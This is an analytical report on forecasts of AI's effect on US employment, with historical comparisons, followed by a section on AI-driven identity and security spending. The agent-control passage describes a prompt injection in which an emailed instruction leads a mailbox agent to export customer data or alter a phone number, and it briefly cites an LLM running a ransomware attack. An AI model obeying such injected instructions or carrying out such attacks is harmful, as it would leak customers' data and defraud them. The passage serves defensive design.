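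The wording of the question also makes a large difference. Only 9% of chief executives told KPMG in March that they would reduce their workforce because of AI that year, while 44% of finance chiefs planned at least some AI-related cuts. Much of that gap could come from companies that planned to cut some jobs and add others. All of these percentages count companies, so a firm adding ten people counts as much as one cutting ten thousand.

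### RSM's forecast for 2026

Joe Brusuelas, chief economist at the accounting and consulting firm RSM, made one of the few forecasts about AI and jobs that have come due. In November 2025, he predicted that 2026 would be a year of "low-hire, more-fire". *Forget the ‘low-hire, low-fire’ jobs market* (Pringle, 2025) reported his view that companies had been holding on to workers they might need later, but would let workers go now that they were investing heavily in technology to raise productivity. He also expected unemployment to rise.

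He correctly forecast low hiring, but layoffs also stayed low in 2026, contrary to his forecast. Unemployment fell, though much of the fall was due to the shrinking labour force.

Brusuelas and Crosby started from much the same idea, that companies with better technology would need fewer people. Crosby described more accurately how companies were adjusting, but that doesn't help predict when they will finish.

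David Mericle, chief US economist at Goldman Sachs, was more cautious the same month. His central forecast was for unemployment to rise by 0.2 percentage points to 4.5% in six months, and he gave a 20% to 25% chance of a rise of half a point or more. Official statistics, which a government shutdown had interrupted, later showed that unemployment was already 4.5% in November. By February 2026 the latest figure was back below 4.3%. If a leading bank could misjudge current unemployment by that much, it would not be surprising for a forecast for 2028 to be wrong by a year or more.

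### The Citrini scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (CitriniResearch, 2026) presents an imaginary memo dated June 30, 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. CitriniResearch, an investment research firm, wrote it in February 2026 with the investor Alap Shah and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, the labour market is at its worst in 2028, the year Crosby expects it to improve.

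The crisis starts in software. Companies find that AI agents can build programs they used to buy, so they demand discounts from their suppliers. They also cut staff and cancel the software licences those employees used. The software suppliers lose revenue, lay off workers and spend part of the savings on AI. Other companies with many office workers do the same.

The dismissed professionals then spend less. Some become drivers or take other low-paid work, which pushes down pay in those jobs. People who still have good jobs start saving in case they are next. CitriniResearch says the richest 10% of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, and estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut non-essential spending by 3% to 4%. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue, buy more AI to protect their profits and dismiss more people. Later, software companies default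 on their debts and well-paid homeowners struggle with their mortgages, so lenders cut back as well.

An ordinary recession would reduce spending on AI, which might stop the spiral. CitriniResearch argues that AI spending would keep growing because it replaces wages. In its example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by $15 million.

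Whether the spiral runs out of control depends on how many further layoffs each layoff causes. If that number is r, and it is less than 1, then

total layoffs = first layoffs ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, 100,000 initial layoffs lead to 200,000 in total, and if r is 0.9, they lead to a million. If r is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else changes. CitriniResearch describes a loop with "no natural brake", which amounts to assuming that r stays at 1 or above. Its critics in effect give reasons why r should be lower.

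The trading firm Citadel Securities published the most detailed reply. In Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), its analysts attacked the chain at four points:

- **Adoption:** The share of Americans using AI at work every day had been fairly stable. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because reorganising a company is expensive.
- **Computing costs:** Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power. Demand would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks.
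- **Spending:** Money that companies save on wages becomes lower prices, profits or investment, so somebody else can spend it.
- **Government:** Democracies would probably respond to mass unemployment with taxes, benefits or regulation.

The spending argument is strong against one part of CitriniResearch's scenario, a period in which measured output booms while demand shrinks. That can't last, because national accounts count output by what people, companies and governments buy or add to their inventories. But the scenario later has output falling for two quarters, which is consistent with this accounting. Spending can also continue without preserving jobs, because a company could spend its savings on data centres that employ few people.

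Computing costs are a more practical obstacle. Flight (2026) argued in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an April follow-up from Citadel Securities, that investors had underestimated how much computing power AI would need. He argued that the need rises with the square of a task's complexity, so a task twice as complex would need four times as much. The memory shortage supports the view that hardware is scarce. But AI developers keep finding ways to do the same task with less computing power, so this limit will probably slow the replacement of workers for a while rather than stop it.

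The scenario's predicted decline is already behind schedule. In the scenario, job openings fall below 5.5 million by October 2026, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each one. The actual number that month was 7.739 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026), with about 0.9 unemployed people for each. Openings in finance and professional services were rising, although the scenario has white-collar openings collapsing. The number of unemployed people in the US would have to grow by about 550,000 a month for 19 months to raise unemployment from 4.0% in November 2026 to the scenario's 10.2% by June 2028.

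These misses make the 2028 date very unlikely, but they don't refute the mechanism, which could start later. A much weaker version, with r well below 1, might still delay a recovery in hiring.

### Reversed layoffs and other dated forecasts

The research firm Forrester predicted that companies would regret many of their AI layoffs. Its *Predictions 2026* forecast that half of the layoffs attributed to AI would be "quietly reversed", with the jobs refilled abroad or at lower pay. Forrester expected many employers to find that replacing people with machines isn't always cheaper or better.

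The prediction is hard to check, because companies may reverse layoffs without announcing it, and a replacement job in another country won't have the old job's title. It also gives little reason to expect a recovery in American hiring. Employers attributed about 142,000 announced cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. If they refilled half of those jobs, all in the US and within a year, that would add about 6,000 hires a month to a monthly total of more than 5 million. The effect would be large only if employers also regretted not hiring people in the first place.

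| Made | Forecaster | Claim | Period | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Forrester | Employers reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs | 2026 | No |
| November 2025 | RSM | Hiring stays low; layoffs and unemployment rise | 2026 | No |
| November 2025 | Goldman Sachs | Unemployment rises to 4.5% | Six months ahead | 20–25% for a rise of at least half a point |
| November 2025 | US executives on the Atlanta Fed's panel | AI cuts employment at their firms by 1.2% | To late 2028 | No |
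| Late 2025 | US finance chiefs | AI-related cuts equal 0.4% of jobs | 2026 | No |
| February 2026 | CitriniResearch | Unemployment reaches 10.2% | June 2028 | No, a scenario |
| August 2026 | Crosby | Job growth could return | By 2028 | No |
| October 2026 | Chief executives surveyed by KPMG | 89% expect to employ more people | To late 2029 | No |

Only Goldman Sachs gave a probability, and its forecast was for 2026. The estimates for 2028 range from a small reduction in employment to mass unemployment. The Federal Reserve was due to publish new economic projections at its December meeting. These normally include unemployment rates for the next few years but no separate estimate of AI's effect.

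### Whether the adjustment has an end

Crosby's explanation for the 2028 recovery requires businesses to finish adjusting to AI, or at least to adjust more slowly. The difference matters because hiring depends on how fast staff numbers are changing, not on how many jobs AI has already replaced.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, a tenth of whom leave each year. Without AI, it would hire 100 people a year to replace them. Instead, it reduces its staff by 50 in 2026 and by another 50 in 2027. The table gives its yearly hires under three assumptions about what happens next.

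| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reductions stop after 2027 | 50 | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| They slow to 20 jobs in 2028 and 10 in 2029 | 50 | 45 | 70 | 78 |
| They continue at 50 jobs a year | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 |

In the first case, hiring doubles in 2028 even though the company never restores any of the 100 jobs. In the second, hiring recovers while AI is still replacing people. Crosby's forecast can therefore come true while AI keeps improving and companies keep shrinking their teams, as long as they shrink them more slowly.

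Continued fast progress in AI could prevent that. Each new generation of models can do some tasks that the previous one couldn't, so a company that has finished reorganising around chatbots may have to start again with agents. The British executives' answers look like the beginning of such a process. They revised their three-year expectation from −0.8% to −1.4%, and the new three-year period ends later. If they keep revising it, businesses will still be adjusting in 2028 to systems that nobody had planned for in 2026.

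There are still good reasons to expect the reductions to slow at some point. Many jobs include physical work, supervision or legal responsibility, which are expensive to automate. Cheaper services can also attract more customers, so a company may need as many people as before to serve them. Citadel Securities cites economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that rising productivity would shorten the working week to 15 hours by the early 21st century. Productivity rose, but people mostly chose to consume more rather than work less.

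A company also can't cut hiring any further once it has stopped hiring. It then has to dismiss staff, which is more expensive and more visible, or shrink more slowly. If many companies reached that point while AI was still improving quickly, hiring would stay low and layoffs would rise, much as Brusuelas predicted for 2026.

The usual S-shaped path of adoption doesn't support the 2028 date either. On that path, a technology spreads fastest when about half of its eventual users have adopted it, so the disruption should be greatest then. By one measure, American companies are well past that point, since Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of US firms already used some form of AI. But two-thirds of the chief executives in the Oliver Wyman Forum survey were still mainly planning or testing AI rather than using it widely. AI replaces workers only when companies use it widely, and if only a third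 of companies had reached that stage in 2026, the fastest change could easily come in 2027 or 2028.

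## How long earlier labour market shocks lasted

Theron McLarty, who runs Skout Advisory, told CRN that change was coming very fast but "there's going to be a lag". He wasn't sure that mid-2028 would bring a return to normal "in terms of the labor pool", because workers had taken "a little while to retool" after earlier shifts. The article doesn't mention which shifts he meant or how long they took.

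Economic history supports McLarty about the workers, but it also shows that total employment can recover without them. After a shock, companies reorganise, total employment recovers, and the people who lost work rebuild their careers, all at different speeds. Crosby's forecast concerns companies and total employment, while McLarty was talking about the workers. Crosby told his audience that AI would be more of a help by 2028 "from a business standpoint", and he expected job growth to return once businesses had adjusted. Both men could be right if employers start hiring again in 2028 but mostly hire people other than those who lost work.

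### How long companies take to reorganise

The US telephone network is a useful test case because one company, AT&T, ran most of it and the mechanical switch did one specific job. In the early 1900s, operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. The mechanical switch, which let callers dial numbers themselves, dates from the 1880s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) report in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and that the whole change took nearly a century.

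AT&T needed automatic switching more as its network grew. An exchange with n subscribers has n(n − 1) / 2 possible connections, so 1,000 subscribers have about 500,000 and 10,000 have about 50 million. Manual switching became hardest in large cities, which generally converted earlier. But similar places could convert at very different times. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) gives the example of Lawrence and Lowell, two manufacturing towns in Massachusetts ten miles apart. Lawrence got dial telephones in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939.

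If similar towns served by the same parent company can adjust 14 years apart, "businesses" may not all adjust to AI by the same year. Early adopters could start hiring again in 2028 while late adopters are still cutting jobs. The disruption would then be milder in any single year but last longer.

### How long total employment takes to recover

Dial telephones eliminated many entry-level jobs without lowering employment among the young women who came later. Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,846 cities that had up to 100,000 people in 1920, 261 of which had switched to dial by 1940. They compared young women in each city before and after the switch, and accounted for other trends by using cities of similar size that hadn't switched.

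The number of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a conversion. Operators made up only about 2% of this group's employment at any one time. But turnover was high, so the conversions may have closed off a first job for 10% to 15% of the women in the largest age groups. Even so, later groups of young women were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones. More of them became typists and secretaries, and some took lower-paid work in food service.

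Much of the new secretarial work appeared in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. They found no sign that young women's wages fell significantly, though wage records from the period are limited. This is an encouraging precedent for Crosby's hope that AI will lead to new kinds of jobs.

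However, job losses seem to have outweighed new jobs in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand. The study also can't date the recovery precisely, because the census recorded each city only once every ten years. It shows that a local economy can replace lost entry-level jobs within about a decade, which is much less specific than a forecast of two years.

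Chinese import competition had worse effects. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared American commuting zones, which are areas where most residents also work. It compared zones that specialised in goods China began to export in large quantities, such as furniture, with zones that made little that competed with Chinese imports. The competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the exposed zones still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. For every 100 factory jobs these zones lost to the imports, about 86 fewer people were in work overall.

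The later study *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used government records that follow individual workers. The table shows how one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports changed employment in a commuting zone.

| Change in percentage points | 2000 to 2010 | 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs, relative to the 2000 working-age population | −0.8 | −1.4 |
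| Other jobs, relative to the same population | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs, relative to the same population | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of current working-age residents with a job | −1.4 | about −1 |

Total employment in the exposed zones took more than a decade to recover and then grew faster than elsewhere, mostly after 2014. The share of residents with a job stayed lower because the population grew even faster. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education. Immigrants in their first American jobs and people who had been children in 2000 took many of them.

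The American labour force is shrinking, so a national recovery from AI may not be able to rely on new workers as much. Employers who wanted to expand in 2028 might have to hire more of the people the disruption had left without work. The time those people need to retrain could then delay the recovery in total employment, and McLarty's objection would apply to Crosby's forecast after all.

The China studies measure how exposed places did relative to less exposed ones, so they don't show how long national employment took to recover. A furniture town can stay depressed for years while the country as a whole adds jobs.

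### Recessions and routine jobs

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine jobs, such as bookkeeping and assembly work, which follow set procedures and are therefore easier to automate. Companies shed most of these jobs during recessions and didn't bring them back when sales improved. Jaimovich and Siu argued that this was why US employment recovered so slowly after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. American payrolls took about four years to regain their earlier peak after 2001 and more than six after the start of 2008.

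*The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* partly supports them. It uses quarterly US data by occupation from 1976 to 2013 and finds that the pattern of employment in both routine and other jobs changed around 1990. Without that change, employment would have recovered much more strongly after all three recessions. But the change doesn't show that technology caused it.

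International evidence is harder to reconcile with their explanation. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, examined 71 recessions in 28 industries and 17 countries from 1970 to 2011. Output recovered more slowly after recent recessions, but employment didn't. Industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots did not regain jobs more slowly than others. If computers and robots were enough to cause jobless recoveries, other developed countries should have had them too.

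Graetz and Michaels suggested two reasons the US may have differed from other countries, according to IZA, a labour economics institute in Germany. American companies may have adopted technology differently, or American policies and institutions may have slowed hiring. For example, longer unemployment benefits might have made people more selective about jobs, and weaker unions might have made workers easier to replace. Either way, the international results make it unsafe to blame technology for a slow American recovery just because the two coincide.

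If Jaimovich and Siu are right about the US, the timing of AI's effect depends heavily on when the next recession comes. Companies that have been reluctant to lay people off might do so when sales fall, then use AI instead of rehiring. A recession in 2027 would make a strong recovery in jobs by 2028 unlikely. If the next recession came in 2029, job growth could return on Crosby's schedule, and the largest AI-related losses could come afterwards.

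### How long the affected people take to recover

The women already working at the switchboards did worse than those who came later. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them by using family trees from a genealogy website to match census records across marriages and name changes. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family situation in the same neighbourhood, and compared operators in cities that automated their exchanges with those in cities that kept manual ones.

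After a conversion, operators were 8 percentage points less likely than those in unconverted cities to have the same job at the next census, ten years after the first. Operators in unconverted cities were more likely than similar women to be operators at the next census, and the 8-point drop is about a third of that difference. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all after a conversion. Those who still had jobs had moved into occupations that paid about 5% less than those of operators in unconverted cities. The effects on younger operators' chances of working were smaller and less certain, partly because many women of that era left paid work after marrying anyway.

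Of 78 operators the US Women's Bureau surveyed after conversions in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later, 33 had found jobs in other industries, and about a third were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and then earned less.

Factory workers exposed to Chinese imports took longer to recover. Autor and colleagues followed people who worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2010, one standard deviation more exposure had lowered their employment rate by nearly 1 percentage point. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but exposed workers who had started on low or middling pay were less likely to reach high-paying jobs, and those from well-paying industries had often moved to industries that paid less.

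They also didn't move away in search of work, though economists had expected them to. The share who took a job in another commuting zone was 1.6 percentage points lower in the more exposed places. Low house prices in depressed areas may have kept them there. Retraining would not have solved that part of the problem unless there were jobs nearby that used the new skills.

Autor and colleagues found that the long decline in factory employment came mainly from young men without degrees no longer entering manufacturing, rather than from existing workers leaving. AI has so far had a similar effect on American payrolls, with employers hiring fewer beginners in occupations exposed to it.

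Losing an established job can affect people for decades. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to measure men's earnings after mass layoffs. The men were under 50 and had held their jobs for at least three years, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*.

Davis and von Wachter added up the losses over 20 years, counting each later year's money for 5% less. When the national unemployment rate was below 6% at the time of the layoff, men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings. When it was above 8%, they lost 2.8 years. For a man who had earned $60,000 a year, that is $84,000 or $168,000. Spread evenly, the smaller loss is a pay cut that lasts 20 years:

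1.4 years' earnings ÷ 12.5 ≈ 11% a year

The 12.5 is roughly what one dollar a year for 20 years is worth today at the same 5% rate. The larger loss comes to about 22% a year.

Workers who lose their jobs to AI could do worse than the milder group, even though unemployment was low, at 4.0%, in November 2026, because hiring was much weaker than would be expected at that rate. This is especially likely if AI has also reduced demand for their skills.

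Most of the people AI may have harmed so far are graduates who did not get a first job in their field, rather than workers who lost existing jobs. Their closest counterparts in the historical studies are the young women who would have become telephone operators but found other office work instead. That comparison is somewhat reassuring, but those women had not spent four years at college preparing to be operators. A computer science graduate who can't find work as a programmer has more to lose by changing fields and may need longer to retrain.

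### The productivity J-curve

The best theoretical case for a delayed upturn is the productivity J-curve. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) developed it for general-purpose technologies, such as computers and AI, which companies in many industries can use. To benefit from one, a company has to redesign its processes, develop new products and train its staff. This work costs money immediately, but official statistics mostly fail to count the result as an investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first. Later, when the redesigned company produces more, measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity.

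Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. In the second year, ten of them stop producing to redesign the company's work around AI. In the third year, those ten return to production, and all 100 employees make 15% more each than before.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units produced | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Measured output per employee | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
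| Output per employee if the redesign counts as ten units | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Official figures would show productivity falling by 10% and then rising by 28%. If the redesign were counted, productivity would stay level and then rise by 15%.

This could fit Crosby's timing if companies are paying for the redesign in 2026 and 2027. They might freeze hiring to cover the cost, then cut prices, win customers and expand in 2028. But several of those steps aren't part of the J-curve theory, which is about how statisticians measure productivity and doesn't predict what happens to jobs.

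Employment in the example could even follow the opposite pattern, rising during the reorganisation and falling once it had succeeded. If customers wanted exactly 100 units every year, the company would need 110 people in the second year, because ten would be busy with the redesign, but only 87 in the third. To keep all 100 employees in the third year, the company would have to sell 15% more.

The J-curve has no set length either. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, an earlier version of the work, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) estimated that counting the missing investments would have raised the level of American productivity by 11.3% at the end of 2004 and by 15.9% at the end of 2017. The gap between official and adjusted productivity was still growing by about 0.3 percentage points a year, decades after companies had begun to use computers. AI's contribution was small but increasing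 at the time.

Recent output figures don't look much like the start of a J-curve. If companies were giving up production to reorganise, measured productivity should be weak, but in the third quarter of 2026 output grew far faster than employment. Some companies may already be past this stage, or spending on data centres may be hiding lost production elsewhere. If the gains have begun, they have not yet brought much hiring.

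### How AI may differ from earlier shocks

AI can spread faster than dial telephones did. AT&T had to install equipment in one city after another, whereas an AI developer can offer a new model to customers everywhere on the same day. This should shorten the time companies take to reorganise, although redesigning the work will still take longer than buying the software.

People are hurt more when an occupation shrinks within a few years, because more of them lose jobs they had trained for. When it shrinks slowly, many workers can stay until they retire, and young people have time to choose something else. Still, total employment can recover even after a fast change. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that telephone operators' jobs in a given city disappeared more abruptly than most jobs threatened by automation today are likely to, and young women still found other work.

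They found it partly because dial telephones did not automate typing. AI, by contrast, affects bookkeeping, programming, customer support and secretarial work at the same time, so when people leave one of these occupations, their most obvious alternative may be shrinking too. This should slow the recovery of total employment. It should also lengthen retraining, because people may have to move into work that is less like their old job, such as nursing or a skilled trade, and takes longer to learn.

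But breadth also has an advantage. Chinese imports devastated places that depended on a few industries, and each factory closure took customers from local shops and restaurants. AI-exposed jobs are spread across many industries, so fewer towns should depend on them as completely. Autor and colleagues report that the damage from Chinese competition was also worse where few residents had been to college, while workers exposed to AI are more likely to have degrees. That should shorten the recovery somewhat, if the growing occupations still need the knowledge a degree provides.

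The most important difference is that AI keeps improving, which lengthens all three timescales. A dial exchange did the same job year after year, so employers could create new office work without expecting the exchange to take over that work too. A company that creates new jobs for people in 2028 may be able to give some of them to an AI agent in 2030. The skills workers retrain for may also lose value before they finish retraining.

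The effects of a labour market shock can last long after the shock stops growing. Exposure to Chinese competition levelled off around 2010, but most of the rebound in local employment came after 2014. In American coal regions, employment rates were still depressed more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980. If AI's disruption peaked in 2027 and national employment took as long to rebound as it did in the areas exposed to China, most of the recovery would come after 2031. A diversified national economy should recover faster than its worst-hit regions, but only once AI stops adding to the disruption.

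## Spending on identity and security as companies adopt AI

Crosby gave growth rates to support his security forecast, but not his forecast about jobs. He told the conference that sales of identity and access management (IAM) were up 21%. Security information and event management (SIEM), the software that gathers activity logs and flags suspicious patterns, was up 12%, and network gateways and firewalls were up 10%.

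CRN wrote that the 21% came from "the latest Circana survey" but gave no period or sales total. The figures probably come from Circana's reseller sales records rather than a survey of buyers, and they may compare the first half of 2026 with the same months of 2025. If so, all three categories grew faster than software and services as a whole, for which Circana reported 8% growth in that half and forecast 4% in the second.

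IAM's 21% growth may account for only a small part of the rise in software and services revenue, which grew by about $1.2 billion, from $14.8 billion to $16.0 billion. If IAM had made up 5% of the earlier total, its growth would have added about $155 million, or 13% of the increase. With a 2% share, it would have added about 5% of the increase.

The price rises that lifted Circana's other hardware figures may also explain part of the 10% figure for firewalls, since many firewalls are physical machines that contain memory.

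Other research firms also expect security spending to grow quickly. Software Strategies Blog's *Only 16% govern third-party AI* analyses forecasts that the research firm Gartner sells to subscribers. *Global Security Spend to Exceed $300 Billion in 2026* (Perini and Soltysik, 2026) gives IDC's forecast from March. IDC has since published a forecast for 2027.

| Market | Source | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
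| IAM, US resellers | Crosby | +21%, period not given | – |
| All software and services, US resellers | Circana | +8% in the first half, +4% forecast for the second | – |
| All security, worldwide | Software Strategies Blog | $247.5 billion, +13.6% | $276.1 billion, +11.6% |
| IAM, worldwide | Software Strategies Blog | about $23.5 billion | $25.5 billion, +8.6% |
| All security, worldwide | Perini and Soltysik | $308 billion, +11.8% | – |
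| All security, worldwide | IDC | – | $361.9 billion, +12.4% |

IDC's figure for 2027 implies spending of about $322 billion in 2026, so the firm has probably raised its estimate since March. Software Strategies Blog calculated that median revenue growth at 17 publicly traded security companies was 17.3% in their latest quarter.

The forecasters disagree about IAM. Perini and Soltysik listed it among the fastest-growing kinds of security software in 2026, but Gartner expects it to grow more slowly than security as a whole in 2027. Crosby's 21% covers American resellers and an earlier period, so both Crosby and Gartner could be right, but it would be risky to assume that 21% growth will continue.

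Gartner also expects growth in total security spending to slow every year after 2026, to 9.9% in 2030. Companies will presumably use more AI each year, so Gartner evidently doesn't expect greater AI use to speed up that growth. Crosby predicted only that AI would keep driving security spending.

### How a company controls an AI agent

Suppose a sales team uses an AI agent to read its shared mailbox and update its customer database. When a customer writes with a new phone number, the agent enters it in the customer's record. The agent needs access to both systems, which only employees used before.

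The quickest way to give an AI agent access to a database is for an employee to share her own password with it. This has become common, according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The database then records every change under her name, so nobody can tell whether she or the agent deleted a record. The agent can also open everything she can, including files unrelated to customers' phone numbers.

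Giving the agent its own identity and making a named person responsible for it is safer. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) write that an access system must then tell agents from people, decide what each agent may do, link the agent to the person it acts for and record its actions. IAM software handles most of these tasks.

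The agent also needs credentials, and many developers use an API key, a long code that a program presents instead of a password. A key often works until somebody cancels it, and anyone who copies it can use it. NIST warns that people leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

It is safer to grant access through OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard. The mail system can issue the agent a token that expires after an hour and only lets it read that one mailbox. The database can issue another that lets it change phone numbers and addresses but not delete customers or export the whole list. An addition to the standard ties the token to a secret cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

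Narrow rights matter more for an AI agent than for an ordinary program, because the agent takes instructions in plain language and reads email from strangers. An attacker could email it an instruction to forward the customer list to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and developers have no reliable way to prevent it. An agent with the two tokens above could not export the list or send mail, even if it tried to obey the email. It could still replace a customer's phone number with the attacker's, which is dangerous if the company phones customers to confirm payments.

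NIST points out that people who get too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading, so the company might do better to require a person's approval only for unusual changes, such as new bank details.

The log should show which agent made each change, whom it was acting for and which email prompted it. SIEM software combines the logs of the mail system and the database. If an agent that normally opens 40 customer records a day opens 4,000 one night after receiving a single email, the SIEM can alert the security team. Sellers often charge for SIEM by how much data it takes in, so busy agents could raise a company's bill even if the company buys nothing new.

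Data classification means labelling information by how sensitive it is. The mailbox may contain contracts and medical notes as well as phone numbers. If the company labels those messages as restricted, its software can stop the agent from opening them or sending them to an outside AI model. Without labels, the software has no reliable way to identify sensitive messages.

When the company retires the agent, it has to cancel the agent's identity and tokens in both systems. Another standard, SCIM, can pass such changes from one system to the next. If nobody removes the agent, its account keeps working unmonitored.

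An administrator could manage one agent like this by hand, but a company with hundreds needs software to track their owners, rights and tokens. Adopting AI could therefore increase sales of IAM.

NIST is still working out what good practice looks like. Its February paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session about a planned demonstration project. The project will start with agents that companies run themselves and leave out those from untrusted outsiders. NIST's cybersecurity centre was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE). NIST has no security products to sell, so its work is good evidence that companies need better control of agents. But it doesn't show how much they need to spend, especially since NIST says existing standards already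 cover many of the basics.

### Data leakage

Theron McLarty, the adviser who doubted Crosby's date for the recovery in jobs, agreed with him about security. He told CRN that people were "really concerned about what they can't see" and that customers increasingly want to prevent data leakage and classify their data. He attributed this demand directly to AI.

Data can leak when an employee pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account to get a summary. The contract is then on another company's servers, and the employer may have no log of the transfer. The chatbot's provider might keep the text or train future models on it, depending on the chatbot's terms.

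AI can also expose data inside a company. A salary spreadsheet shared with the whole staff by mistake may go unnoticed for years. An AI assistant that searches every file an employee can open might then quote from it in answer to an innocent question. This helps explain why McLarty's customers asked about classification as well as leakage.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* includes 858,440 cases in which monitoring software flagged data going to generative AI tools. Employees most often sent source code, and 3.2% of the cases involved research or technical documents. The share of employees who regularly used AI on work devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year, and 67% of AI users did so through accounts their employer didn't manage. If the 67% figure also holds for regular users, about 30% of all employees regularly used AI through such accounts.

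Some of these figures seem to come from a company with an interest in the result. Cybersensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* attributes the 67% and 45% to Keep Aware, which sells browser security. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports that Netskope, another security vendor, counted an average of 223 incidents a month per organisation in which users sent sensitive data to AI applications. Both counts include any case where data went somewhere it shouldn't have, whether or not anyone misused it. Companies that install monitoring software will also find leaks that other companies miss.

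McLarty was describing his own customers, and he advises them for a living. Still, his account fits the rapid rise in AI use at work better than an explanation based on sales pressure alone.

### What breach studies show

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025. Almost a hundred organisations supplied cases, including investigators, insurers and law enforcement agencies, so the figures depend less on customers of Verizon's own security services. The breaches aren't a random sample, because many victims never report them.

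The case for spending on identity rests partly on what attackers do after they get in. Abuse of login credentials was the most common way in the year before, but in Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) it was the way in for 13% of breaches, compared with 31% for software flaws. Passwork, which sells password management software, cites Verizon's data as showing credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, and describes it as the most common weak point across attacks. In 83% of cases where attackers gained extra privileges, they did so without exploiting a software flaw, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. They often relied on excessive permissions and poor settings instead.

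Better IAM would help with those problems, but companies would have them even without AI. Verizon's data also end before AI agents became common in 2026, so they can't show how often attackers take over agents' accounts.

IBM's annual study, which deals with AI more directly, covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. AI-related breaches made up 21% of the total, up from 13% a year earlier, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Among organisations that had an AI-related incident, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 46% of organisations in the study secured the accounts and keys that software uses in their AI work.

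IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, so the 92% figure doesn't show whether they lacked these controls more often than other companies. The figure was down from 97% in the previous year's study, which Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) cites. IBM's finding about how attackers got in is more useful. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) reports that in about one in five affected companies, they came through a compromised API, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. The mailbox agent depends on connections like these.

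IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) recommends that companies secure AI agents' identities, and IBM sells products for controlling those identities. Security teams also have a stake in the results, since SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that they use IBM's study to justify their next budget.

Gartner sells research to security vendors but doesn't sell security products itself. In its surveys, reported by Software Strategies Blog, 34% of organisations managed agents' identities with tools designed for people, and another 15% had no approach. Half had no defined way to limit what agents could access. In a separate 2025 survey of 299 organisations, 94% had seen the number of machine identities rise over the past year, and 58% had suffered at least one incident in which someone compromised a machine identity linked to AI.

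These surveys support Crosby's view that companies need better identity controls for AI. They are weaker evidence that companies are already buying such controls, because an organisation that manages its AI agents with tools designed for people may not have bought anything new.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

AI can raise security spending even at companies that don't use it, because attackers do. This differs from Crosby's explanation, which was that companies need security to use AI themselves. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data sought AI's help with 15 known techniques. Fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved rare techniques, so AI mostly helped attackers do familiar things. Cisco, which sells security products, describes a more advanced case from July 2026, in which an LLM ran an entire ransomware attack after getting in through an unpatched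 service.

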